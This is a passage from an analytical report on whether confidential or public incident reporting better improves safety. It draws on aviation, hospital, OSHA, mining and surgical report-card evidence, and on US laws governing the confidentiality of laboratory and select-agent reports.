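Researchers can also compare reporting before and after a sudden rule change. Airlines do not become twice as dangerous within a few months, so if reports double after a new law, people have probably become more willing to report. But a new law often changes several things at once, such as the form, the definition of an incident and the duty to report, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Canada's regulator, for example, got many more reports of human error after only adding examples to its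 form.

Danish figures on runway incursions probably reflect both more reporting and better safety. In the autumn of 2002, Denmark's aviation regulator ran a campaign about these incidents, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. In private aviation, reported incursions rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine by 2006, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007). Christensen treats the decline as an improvement in safety, which is plausible. The campaign is unlikely to have made pilots more careless in its first year, so the earlier rise probably came from pilots learning to recognize and report incursions.

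### What laboratory staff say

The clearest count of unreported laboratory accidents comes from *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* (Lessa, Succi and da Silva, 2025), a study of an institute in Rio de Janeiro that breeds and supplies animals for research. Of the 134 workers invited to fill in a questionnaire, 53 did. They described 29 accidents from 2014 to 2019, mostly minor ones such as bites and scratches. The occupational health office had records of only 16, so 13 were missing. The workers believed that 18 were on record, so a survey that relied only on their answers would have counted 11 unreported accidents instead of 13.

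Burmen and Osoga (2015), in *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya*, surveyed 116 people from 108 health facilities in connection with a national biosafety training program. Of these, 89 had experienced an incident such as a spill or a needlestick, and 56 of the 89 (63%) said they had reported it. Only 25 of the 116 respondents worked somewhere with a system for reporting exposures, so at least 31 people must have reported without one, presumably by telling a supervisor. Burmen and Osoga did not record why the other 33 didn't report, but many of them may have had nowhere to send a report.

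*Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices* describes a third survey, of the people who receive reports. Manheim sent it in January 2020 to the mailing list of ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association. Sixty biosafety officers answered, most of them apparently in the United States. Forty-nine agreed that workers understood the importance of reporting for their own safety, and 49 agreed that workers had significant reasons not to report. The table compares the officers' explanations with those of the 14 Brazilian workers who had failed to report an accident. The officers could choose several reasons.

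| Officers' explanations for workers' silence (49 officers) | Number | Workers' own explanations (14 workers) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of funding | 29 | The accident was minor | 8 |
| Loss of their job | 25 | They were unwilling to report | 2 |
| Complexity and difficulty of reporting | 25 | No protocol existed for treating the injury | 2 |
| Social pressure | 24 | Too much bureaucracy | 1 |
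| | | Such accidents happened often | 1 |

Neither list includes publicity. This may partly reflect how the questions were asked, because an officer choosing from a list might not have thought to add a missing reason. Publicity could also lead to a loss of funding, though a funder can withdraw its money without any publicity. Punishment is prominent among the officers' explanations but absent from the workers'. The two workers who were "unwilling" to report may have been afraid, but most of the 14 did not think the accident was worth the trouble of reporting.

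Several things could explain the difference. The officers were guessing at other people's motives, and the workers may not have wanted to admit to fear. Most of the officers with a level 3 laboratory also oversaw more dangerous work than the Brazilian institute's routine handling of animals. Still, workers can be wrong about which incidents are minor. None of the five scratches in the Brazilian study appeared in the official records, although animal scratches can transmit disease and nearly a third of respondents worked with monkeys or other primates.

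In all three surveys, people seem to have reported more when the danger was obvious. The Kenyan staff were more likely to report injuries from needles and other sharp objects than other incidents. One of the biosafety officers guessed that far fewer than 5% of near misses at their institution were reported, but perhaps more than 95% of incidents with the most dangerous pathogens, known as select agents. This is only one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, fear cannot be the main reason people don't report near misses, because incidents with select agents are the ones that can bring federal investigators and large fines.

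Fear of exposure seems to matter more when a report has to leave the institution. In Manheim's survey, 63% of the officers said reports usually stayed inside it. Even among the 41 officers with a level 3 laboratory, only 14 sent any reports to a national agency. The law often does not require institutions to pass reports on, so the survey does not show how many more they should have sent. But one officer complained that outsiders "like to judge the incident, but never get the rest of the story," and Manheim thinks institutions have strong incentives to avoid liability and bad press.

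The same fear may have affected responses to the survey. No officer reported having a level 4 laboratory, although the safety officers of such laboratories are active on the mailing list. The only two respondents with more than 100 people in level 3 laboratories answered every question except the one about level 4. Manheim suspects they skipped it deliberately, because so few institutions have a level 4 laboratory that the answer could have identified them. He estimates the response rate at only about 9%, and officers with something to hide had a reason to ignore the survey.

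CDC provides more direct evidence of fear. After the anthrax and bird flu accidents of 2014, the agency asked a panel of outside experts to examine its laboratories. According to HICprevent's *Panel* (2015), a summary on an infection-control blog, the panel found that a "significant percentage" of staff worried that reporting an exposure would have repercussions for themselves or the agency. Some who worked with select agents feared the regulator in particular. In the bird flu case, the scientists interviewed at each step worried that they had broken the select agent rules, but none mentioned a similar worry about biosafety. Repercussions for the agency could include bad publicity, but the only specific fear in the summary is of regulatory trouble.

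None of this evidence compares reporting in the same laboratory before and after outsiders exposed it. Other industries come closer.

### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

In 1997 Denmark's aviation regulator had to reveal the contents of its incident reports under the country's freedom of information act. Airlines and other operators criticized it, and the accident investigation board stopped giving it supplementary information. According to Christensen, the regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

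This is the best evidence that publicity reduces reporting. Flying in Denmark is very unlikely to have become twice as safe in two years, and Christensen mentions no other change that could explain the fall. The investigation board's reaction is also revealing, because the board was a public body with no pilot's license or passengers to lose. But the evidence is one line in a presentation given ten years later by an official of the agency that had sought a new law. He gives no yearly counts for that period and does not say whether pilots stopped writing reports or airlines stopped forwarding them.

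It is also not certain that people feared the newspapers more than the police. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, says that pilots' reports had not been protected from release to the press or from use in a prosecution. A pilot might therefore have worried that an article would attract a prosecutor. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), based on an account by an air traffic control official, says that by 2000 people in Danish aviation were concerned that controllers were not reporting cases in which aircraft had come too close together, especially if the controllers were partly to blame. It attributes this to fear of sanctions.

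Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001 to require pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report a wide range of incidents. Anyone who reported within 72 hours could not be prosecuted or disciplined, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. The law also exempted the reports from freedom of information requests and made it an offense for officials to disclose who had sent them.

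Reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75% compared with the old system, and the regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About a quarter came from air traffic control, and many of those described types of incident that nobody had reported to the regulator before. The increase lasted, and by March 2007 the system had received 20,722 reports, or about 3,700 a year.

The law deserves less credit for this increase than it might seem to. If flight reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the law took effect, a 75% increase would only have brought them back close to that level. The law also made failing to report punishable by a fine, so immunity was not the only new incentive for controllers to report. Denmark's own paper attributes the improvement to the whole package of measures. The duty to report and the immunity may have depended on each other, because the duty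 alone would have forced controllers to supply evidence against themselves.

Under the Danish system, the regulator published an anonymized summary of incidents every year and added analysis of their causes from 2004. Although the public took a keen interest, reports kept arriving at much the same rate.

### A prosecution in the Netherlands

On December 10, 1998, in poor visibility, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead. They stopped in time, according to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022). The near miss led to a criminal case against air traffic controllers.

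Accounts of the case differ. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control organization, says a court convicted three controllers in 2002. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) says two LVNL employees were convicted and neither was punished. LVNL was angry about the case and thought the organization should have been the defendant.

According to an editorial on the news site FlightGlobal, LVNL claimed that controllers filed half as many incident reports after the prosecution began in 2000. In its own later account, LVNL says only that reports "tumbled," and places the fall after the convictions. LVNL opposed the prosecution and wanted the law changed, so its monthly figures would be more convincing than its summaries.

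Some evidence supports its account. A safety official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, told FlightGlobal that he had not seen a similar decline across Europe. That suggests a Dutch cause, although Eurocontrol's central reporting system was too new to be a reliable comparison. Houtman's master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (2009), drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, mostly with people in aviation and the justice system. He found that harsher use of the criminal law went with less willingness to report in some fields. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police and then worked for LVNL, so he had experience of both enforcement and air traffic control. However, his evidence is mainly what people told him about their attitudes, and he did not measure how often they reported.

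He found that pilots and controllers were often willing to tell investigators what had happened, even if it incriminated them, and did not ask for a lawyer first. This casts some doubt on the idea that people carefully weigh the legal risks. A 28-year-old pilot was appalled to learn that her honest account of a hypothetical collision could get her arrested. A law that few people know about will not deter them from reporting, but a prosecution of colleagues probably will, because everyone at the same airport hears about it.

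The lack of a penalty in the Schiphol case also suggests that the size of the punishment mattered less than the investigation, trial and conviction. A trial also exposes people publicly, and the Dutch evidence doesn't separate the effect of exposure from that of prosecution. In *Drawing the Line*, Leiden University psychologist Hudson gives three reasons why aviation workers may keep quiet: they may look unprofessional, their superiors may not want to hear the message, and they may be prosecuted for something they admitted voluntarily. The first two would discourage workers even if no journalist or prosecutor saw the report.

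The Netherlands later adopted rules that limit prosecutions mainly to serious events caused by intent or gross negligence. Prosecutors cannot use a person's own report as evidence against that person. LVNL says that no prosecutions have arisen from commercial aviation in more than ten years and that it now has an excellent reporting culture, though it gives no figures. LVNL also tells the prosecutor directly whenever a serious incident occurs. If its description of the culture is accurate, controllers can accept a prosecutor knowing about an incident as long as they can predict what the prosecutor will do.

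In an article by Moxon, Eurocontrol said that unwarranted prosecution leads to a "don't get caught" culture with few reports. According to another FlightGlobal article, it later blamed poor reporting rates in most European countries on weak legal protection. This interpretation may be right, but Eurocontrol was campaigning for such protection.

### When a promise of confidentiality fails

Workers may also stop reporting when a system that promised them secrecy lets them down. GAO describes three such cases, though only briefly.

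New Zealand's original aviation reporting system failed after a breach of confidentiality. Australia's had worked for many years when a fatal accident brought demands for redress and pressure from the regulator. This led to someone's identity being indirectly revealed and to a change in the law. A representative of the Australian system said in 2008 that reporting had fallen. GAO gives no numbers for either country, so we can't tell how much reporting fell in Australia or how soon after the breach.

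In the third case, four major U.S. airlines withdrew from a voluntary program after courts forced the disclosure of information from one of the voluntary reporting systems that the FAA oversees. The companies made this decision, whether or not their pilots agreed. A company has its own reasons to fear a court order, because lawyers for injured passengers could use its internal reports to show that it knew about a hazard. All four airlines had rejoined by the time GAO published its report in 2010.

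Some confidential reporting systems are weak even though they have never had a breach of confidentiality. Canada's system for aviation, rail and shipping had only enough money for less than one employee per province. Workers may send few reports to a system like that because they have noticed that nobody has time to act on them.

### The veterans' hospitals

The experience of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the US military, appears to contradict much of this. In 1999 it set up a center for patient safety, which offered staff two ways to report. They could tell the patient safety manager at their own hospital, who would know their name, or report in confidence to the NASA office that runs aviation's ASRS.

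Nearly everyone reported to their own hospital rather than to NASA. According to GAO, internal reports rose from 300 in 2000 to 75,000 in 2005, while NASA received about one report for every 1,000 internal ones. These figures are evidence against the idea, which the early history of ASRS might suggest, that workers report only to an outsider who cannot punish them. The department closed the NASA channel at the end of fiscal year 2009 to save money.

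The hospitals had worked to earn this trust. At the most successful hospital that GAO studied, administrators held more than 100 small meetings about the new system. They told staff about a plane crash that might not have happened if the first officer had challenged the captain, and discussed why nurses find it hard to challenge doctors. Some hospitals awarded a plate of cookies for the month's best report. Doctors and nurses also took turns on the teams that analyzed reports, so they could see that reports usually led to new procedures rather than reprimands. In a 2004 review, GAO found that three of the four hospitals it examined were shifting toward reporting.

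The increase came partly from a change in which events were reported. Staff had previously reported only the most serious events, such as suicides and operations on the wrong part of the body. The new system also accepted close calls, which are far more common, so the 250-fold rise from 300 to 75,000 overstates how much more candid staff became.

More importantly, the hospitals never tested how publicity affects reporting, because a law more than 15 years older than the reporting system prohibited disclosure of the internal reports. The law imposed fines for violations and made exceptions for Congress and law enforcement. Staff had to trust their hospital not to punish them, but they didn't have to rely on it to keep their reports from the press. The episode is good evidence that workers will give their names to an employer they trust, but it doesn't show much about what they would do if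 a local newspaper could request the reports.

The few people who reported to NASA may also have had the most to fear. GAO calls the outside channel a "safety valve" for people who felt unable to report to their own hospital. Its value depended on what those people reported, which we can't learn by comparing the number of reports.

The select agent program provides weaker evidence about the effect of publicity. Laboratories sent it more reports in 2018, when it was publishing annual summaries, than around 2010, when it was not. Publication evidently did not stop the reports, but the guidance, the number of laboratories and the number of accidents may also have changed, and two years are too few to show a trend.

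### The person, the institution and the event

Publishing accounts of incidents seems to deter few people from reporting if the accounts don't identify anyone. Danish pilots and controllers kept reporting while the regulator published its summaries, and American pilots report even though anyone can search the ASRS database. But in a laboratory as small as the one in St. Louis, publishing an account of the incident may reveal who was involved.

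Punishment appears to deter individuals more than being identified does. Patient safety managers in the veterans' hospitals and Danish incident investigators knew who had reported, and the reports still came in. In the Netherlands, a prosecution apparently halved reporting even though it ended without a penalty. Fear can also affect what people regard as an incident. FAA officials found a strongly punitive culture among aircraft mechanics, who assumed that if a supervisor told them to break a rule, the result could not be unsafe and so was not reportable.

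Publicity about an institution mainly affects the people who decide whether to pass a report on. The four American airlines left a program, some of the companies that Hammond pressed for minutes left NIH's register, and Texas A&M kept its worker's infection from CDC. Regulators can counter an institution's reasons for silence more easily than a worker's fear. They can inspect the institution's records and fine it for withholding reports, but those powers don't help them find out about a pricked finger that only the worker knows about.

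Many incidents go unreported for reasons that have little to do with fear of exposure. The Brazilian workers thought their scratches were trivial, and most of the Kenyan staff had no reporting system. Neither a promise of confidentiality nor a journalist's request for records would have changed that. Clear examples of what to report, and someone who visibly acted on the reports, might have helped.

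## Which approach makes work safer?

The approach that produces more incident reports does not necessarily prevent more accidents, because reports don't make a laboratory safer unless someone acts on them. Publicity might halve reporting and still make a laboratory safer if managers deal with problems more readily when neighbors and funders can read about them.

### How much exposure has to achieve

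Suppose that *N* incidents happen in a laboratory in a year. Workers notice a share *n* of them and report a share *r* of those they notice. The laboratory then fixes the cause of a share *f* of the reported incidents. The number of fixes is

*N* × *n* × *r* × *f*

If each fix prevents one later incident, the number of fixes is also the number of incidents prevented. Suppose that fear of exposure divides *r* by *k*, while pressure from outsiders multiplies *f* by *g*. The laboratory then makes *g*/*k* times as many fixes as before, so exposure prevents more incidents only if *g* is greater than *k*. For example, if exposure halves reporting, it has to more than double the share of reports that lead to a fix.

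The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Exposure halves the number of reports in both right-hand columns, which differ only in how strongly managers respond to the pressure.

| | Confidential reporting | Exposure, weak response | Exposure, strong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noticed | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Reported | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of reports that lead to a fix | 25% | 40% | 60% |
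| Fixes | 10 | 8 | 12 |

If a laboratory already fixes more than half of the problems reported to it, public exposure that halves reporting will leave fewer problems fixed, even if the laboratory then fixes every one it hears about. In the Berlin department that built LabCIRS, every report led to some preventive measure, so acting on a larger share of reports could not have made up for losing any. A laboratory that files its reports without reading them would lose much less if reporting fell.

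The Danish and Dutch aviation figures both suggest that *k* is about two, but the evidence is thin. Nobody seems to have measured *g* for laboratories.

The result changes if other laboratories learn from the reports, and this can matter more than the reporting rate. Suppose a confidential system circulates each lesson without names, and five other laboratories make the same fix and prevent one incident each. The 10 fixes in the first column then prevent 60 incidents. If other laboratories learn nothing under exposure, even fixing all 20 reported problems would prevent only 20. If instead confidential reports stay inside the laboratory, while a newspaper story leads five other laboratories to copy each fix, the eight fixes in the middle column prevent 48 incidents and the confidential system prevents 10.

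The model also gives every report equal value, which exaggerates the damage from a drop in reporting when many people know about the same hazard. If ten workers know that an alarm is faulty, and each independently has a 40% chance of reporting it, the safety office has a more than 99% chance of hearing about it. If each worker's chance falls to 20%, the office's chance is still 89%. For a pricked finger that only one worker knows about, the same fall halves the office's chance of hearing.

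The share of reports that lead to fixes depends on how many reports come in. ASRS staff could fully process only a fifth of the reports pilots sent. If a laboratory's safety officer has time to investigate 15 reports a year, receiving 40 instead of 20 helps only if the officer can pick out more important ones to investigate.

Most importantly, exposure might reduce *N* itself. Managers who fear bad publicity may take more care to prevent incidents, even if no one reports any. Researchers have measured this effect better than any other in the debate.

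### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, told its regional offices to issue a press release about any employer whose fine reached a cutoff, set at $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in the other three. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. OSHA's director, David Michaels, called this "regulation by shaming."

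Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 is probably not much more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but is considerably more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Employers could not aim to stay below the cutoff, because OSHA had announced it only internally. Any later difference between employers just above and just below it is therefore probably due to the publicity.

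Johnson looked mainly at other employers in the same sector within five kilometers, since they were the most likely to see the news. He counted the violations that OSHA inspectors found there over the following three years. If the first employer's fine was just above the cutoff, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at its neighbors. But the regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. The average without one was 2.3, so this is a fall of 73%.

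*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. An earlier version of the study, Johnson (2017), put the figure at 40 or more, which shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions about how far the effect reaches.

The size of the effect is uncertain even among close neighbors. The standard error in the study's *Online Appendix* implies a range from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end exceeds the baseline average. The effect also shrinks with distance, to about 0.8 fewer violations within 10 kilometers and 0.7 within 50. Still, all of these estimates show fewer violations. In the earlier version, Johnson found no effect at any of the false cutoffs he tried.

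Fewer violations may not mean fewer injuries, so he also counted the inspections that OSHA opens after a death or an accident that hospitalizes at least three workers. The 2017 version found 47% fewer of these inspections among neighbors of employers just above the cutoff. That estimate is barely statistically significant, but such accidents are hard to conceal, so it is unlikely that employers were just reporting fewer of them.

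The effect of publicity on the employers it named is less clear. They had fewer violations at later inspections overall, but when Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. News coverage of a laboratory may therefore work mostly by warning others.

Much of the neighbors' improvement looks like general caution rather than the copying of a particular fix. Violations of the rules named in the press release fell by 0.22 per inspection, and violations of all other rules fell by the same amount. The neighbors may also have learned something from the named violations, which were less common to begin with and so fell further in proportion, by about 25% against 15%.

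A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations within 10 kilometers where unions were strong, but had no detectable effect where they were weak. Johnson's explanation is that workers used the news to demand safer conditions, and that employers acted to avoid such demands. Laboratory workers may have less leverage, especially graduate students who depend on a supervisor for their degree.

The study cannot show whether publicity is worth a loss of reports, because OSHA's inspectors had found the violations themselves. Some inspections began with a worker's complaint, but the agency did not rely on anyone admitting a mistake. Its press releases therefore deterred violations without obviously making people less candid. The study is a good argument for publishing what inspectors find in laboratories, but a much weaker one for publishing what workers volunteer. Published inspection findings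 and confidential reporting can coexist, as long as the findings do not come from the workers' confidential reports.

Publishing inspection findings also helps only if the inspectors find the violations, which CDC at first failed to do at Texas A&M.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law about banks. The clause required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to include safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths at their mines in their financial reports.

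Most of this information was already public. The mine-safety regulator had posted inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, but few people looked there. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore test what happens when public information reaches more people. It compared mines whose owners had to include these records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not, before and after the requirement took effect.

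Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% in the first group relative to the second, and injuries fell by 13%. The two groups had followed similar trends since 2000 and had reacted alike to an earlier mine-safety law that applied to both, so the disaster itself is less likely to explain the difference.

Mine operators themselves report injuries to the regulator, so underreporting could explain some of the 13% fall in injuries. But owners had little new reason to hide ordinary injuries, because the financial reports had to list deaths and citations but not those injuries. The fall in citations is also hard to attribute to concealment, since inspectors issue them.

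Improving safety reduced coal mines' output per hour of work, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue. Owners may have accepted this cost because investors were paying attention. When a company disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%, and mutual funds reduced their holdings.

Universities and government laboratories have no share price, though a funder or a legislature might play a similar role. The comparison with laboratories is also weak because the records were already online, so the study measures the effect of more attention rather than of ending secrecy. It does suggest that posting an incident list online, as Galveston does, may achieve little unless somebody with influence reads it.

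### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for each surgeon. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often know things about a patient that aren't in any database. A surgeon could therefore lower their published rate by operating better or by declining the patients most likely to die.

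Early studies found that deaths among bypass patients fell in New York, which looked like a success. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, got a similar result when they counted only patients who had the operation. They then studied about 1.8 million elderly Americans who had heart attacks from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery afterwards, so surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could not affect who was counted.

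Compared with those in other states, hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania performed more bypass operations after the report cards appeared, but on healthier patients. Among sicker patients, meaning those hospitalized in the year before their heart attack, the share who returned with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate also rose in one of the two main analyses. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had made them accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

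The report cards did some good, since more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the harm was greater, at least in the short run. Their data covered at most the first four years, and they cautioned that bad surgeons might improve or leave over a longer period.

Laboratories could respond to publicity in the same way, by avoiding work that might add to their published incident count. That would be an improvement if they cancelled dangerous experiments of little value, and many critics of gain-of-function research would welcome it. But somebody has to test a patient's sample for a dangerous infection, and if the best-equipped laboratories decline, the sample may go to a less well-equipped one. A public list that doesn't account for how much dangerous work each laboratory does would encourage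 laboratories to turn such samples away.

The report cards and OSHA's press releases also publicized different things. OSHA named employers for breaking rules, which employers can stop doing. New York published deaths, which depend partly on how sick the patient is, so surgeons could improve their scores more easily by avoiding the sickest patients than by getting better at surgery. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only a few studies from very different industries. If it is right, publishing a laboratory's violations should do more good and less harm than ranking laboratories by their infections.

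### What evaluations of confidential systems can show

Confidential systems seem to have no study comparable to Johnson's. ASRS has covered all of American aviation since 1976, so there is no similar group of pilots without it to compare. A fall in crashes since then could equally come from better aircraft, better training or the safety board's public investigations. The 1994 review of ASRS assessed how useful the system was to the FAA, not its effect on accidents.

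Individual cases are better evidence. In the case of the two contradictory charts of 2023, each step from report to fix is visible. It is reasonable to believe that the system has prevented accidents this way, but we cannot say how many, or whether the FAA would have found the same errors without it.

The fall in runway incursions in Danish private aviation is closer to a measure of safety. But this count also depends on what gets reported, and the regulator's campaign may have caused part of the fall.

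Incident reports are also less useful when they lead to weak remedies. In a 2008 study of the veterans' hospitals, changes to equipment and procedures worked, while training did not. A laboratory that answers every report with a training session could therefore record a fix for each one and still prevent very little. After the St. Louis needlestick, NIH recommended training and safer needles, and the needles seem more likely to help. This problem affects both approaches, since an institution under public pressure may prefer a remedy it can announce quickly.

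### The 2025 collision over Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

The helicopter was flying a published route that crossed the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on that approach, and less if it flew farther out over the river. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony by the NTSB's chairwoman, reproduces the final report's analysis. FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 include 4,067 encounters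 near the airport in which a helicopter on this route or the one joining it came within 1,000 feet of an airplane. In 348 of them, the distance was 500 feet or less.

The FAA's tracking data did not depend on pilots reporting candidly. In the model's terms, nearly every encounter was recorded and almost none led to a fix. The hole at Davis-Besse had gone unrecognized, whereas the FAA had the evidence and did not analyze it properly. According to AVweb, the board's finding of probable cause includes the FAA's "failure to regularly review and evaluate helicopter routes and available data."

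People had also warned about the helicopter routes. After a near miss at the same place in 2013, a working group recommended removing or relocating the route. The FAA did neither, as an NTSB investigator explained in Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). A retired air traffic specialist who later checked compliance at the airport's tower told investigators he had raised concerns about the routes with the tower's manager. FAA rules required annual reviews of the routes, but the agency could not document any for the Washington area.

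The controllers' warning system shows how too many alerts can reduce attention to each one. An alarm sounds when two aircraft seem to be on conflicting paths, and the board cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of these alarms are a nuisance. The alarm was audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the half hour before the collision. When it sounded for the two aircraft that collided, the controller asked the helicopter crew within about six seconds whether they could see the jet. They said they could, but they had probably misidentified it or not yet found it. The board recommended alarms that indicate how serious a conflict is. A reporting system that receives thousands of accounts also needs a way to indicate how serious each one is.

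These findings are a problem for the aviation model, even though they do not draw on ASRS reports and so do not test ASRS. ASRS leaves action to others, most importantly the FAA. The FAA had not acted on 4,067 recorded encounters, so more reports might not have helped.

The response was much faster once the danger was public. On March 11, 2025, the board published an urgent recommendation to close the dangerous stretch of the route when the runway was in use. Three days later, the FAA removed the stretch from its charts. But the publicity followed a collision that killed 67 people, and the FAA had already restricted the airspace immediately after the collision, so the episode does not show that publishing the near misses in 2018 would have had the same effect.

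### Why nobody knows for laboratories

No study seems to have linked either approach to fewer infections or releases in laboratories. The Texas A&M case shows that exposure can close a dangerous laboratory, and the Berlin system shows that anonymous reports can lead to repairs, but neither case has a comparison from which to estimate how many accidents were prevented.

Evidence that a reporting rule reduces laboratory infections would be hard to collect because infections are rare. Canada recorded 25 confirmed or suspected infections in seven years, or about 3.6 a year, across roughly a thousand licensed laboratories. If a new rule halved that rate, Canada would expect 12 or 13 infections over the next seven years, but such small counts vary so much by chance that a standard statistical test would have only about an even chance of detecting the improvement. If the rule cut infections by only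 a fifth, researchers would need nearly 50 years of records before the change and as many after it to have the same chance.

A single laboratory can learn even less from its own record. A laboratory with a true rate of one illness every five years would have about a 5% chance of going 15 years without one, as Galveston's high-containment laboratory says it did. Releases that spread in the community are rarer still, but they account for much of the potential harm.

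Changes in workers' candor also distort counts of infections, as they do counts of other incidents.

Researchers could reduce both problems by measuring something that is more common and does not depend on people choosing to report it. Inspectors could count unsafe practices on unannounced visits, much as Johnson used violations. For some pathogens, laboratories could regularly test the blood of everyone who works with them, which would catch infections that workers had not noticed. A regulator could then introduce confidential reporting in some laboratories a few years before others, or publish inspection findings only above an undisclosed cutoff, and compare the results.

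## Can confidentiality be kept, and who checks what is kept secret?

A regulator's trial of confidential reporting would be useful only if workers believed their reports would stay secret. In the United States, that secrecy depends on laws that Congress mostly wrote for other purposes. GAO calls the legal protections in aviation, nuclear power and health care a patchwork, and most of them do not stop Congress or law enforcement from obtaining the documents. Without special protection, a report written before an accident can usually be used as evidence in court afterward.

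### The law on select agent reports

Reports about select agents have unusually firm protection. A June 2002 law, now part of the U.S. Code, bars the federal agencies involved from disclosing any notification of a release, theft or loss under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress applied the ban retroactively to 1996. A later Congress could also change the rules for reports that laboratories have already filed, perhaps to allow their disclosure.

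The ban on disclosure covers the whole notification, but inspection reports have less protection. Agencies must withhold a laboratory's security measures, but they withhold its identity and the agents it holds only if they determine that disclosure would endanger public health or safety. This arrangement roughly fits the evidence from OSHA's press releases. However, OSHA named the employers, and an account of violations at an unnamed laboratory would put much less pressure on anyone.

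The ban applies only to federal agencies, so a state university may still have to release its own records under state law, as Texas A&M did. The federal law also does not authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress.

Confidential data shared with Congress has leaked once already. Some time before September 2010, CDC gave Congress data from select agent reports, and information about specific laboratories then reached the press. GAO says only that it "somehow leaked." CDC responded by sending Congress copies without identifying details and setting up a controlled reading room for auditors and congressional staff who needed to see more. GAO does not date the leak, so nobody can compare reporting before and after it. GAO warned that laboratory workers might remember the leak if the government asked them to report voluntarily.

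### Commercial secrets and hospital records

INPO's reports on nuclear plants fall under a different exemption, for confidential commercial information. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a watchdog group, asked the NRC for INPO reports it held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not customarily release them to the public. Courts applied a stricter test to information that companies had to submit. The agency generally had to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain in future.

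In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the requirement that disclosure cause competitive harm. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the agriculture department how much each store took in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

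The ruling makes it easier for a company to keep an accident report secret after giving it to a regulator, even if the report was compulsory. Universities benefit less, because the exemption covers only commercial or financial information, and a student's needlestick injury is hard to classify as either. A national system for laboratories would probably need its own exemption, like the one for select agent reports.

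Hospitals have their own privilege under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, but courts have disagreed about what it covers. The act protects material that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization, a body that analyzes reports from many hospitals. It does not protect original medical records or information that the hospital keeps separately. The difficult cases concern incident reports that state law requires but that a hospital stores in its protected system.

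In *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), Kentucky's Supreme Court let hospitals keep such information in protected files as long as they also met their duties to the state. If a hospital had not, a judge could search those files for whatever the state should have received. But in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that records the state required a hospital to make or keep were not privileged, and that a patient's family could obtain them under the state constitution. A nurse filling in an incident form can hardly predict whether a judge will later treat it as protected.

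### Destroying the name

A legal promise of confidentiality can fail because an official leaks a report, a judge reads an exception broadly or a legislature changes the law. For this reason, once NASA has finished with an ASRS report, it destroys the identifying part so that nobody can reveal the name after that. GAO credits this practice with keeping the reports confidential despite pressure from the FAA and others to reveal them.

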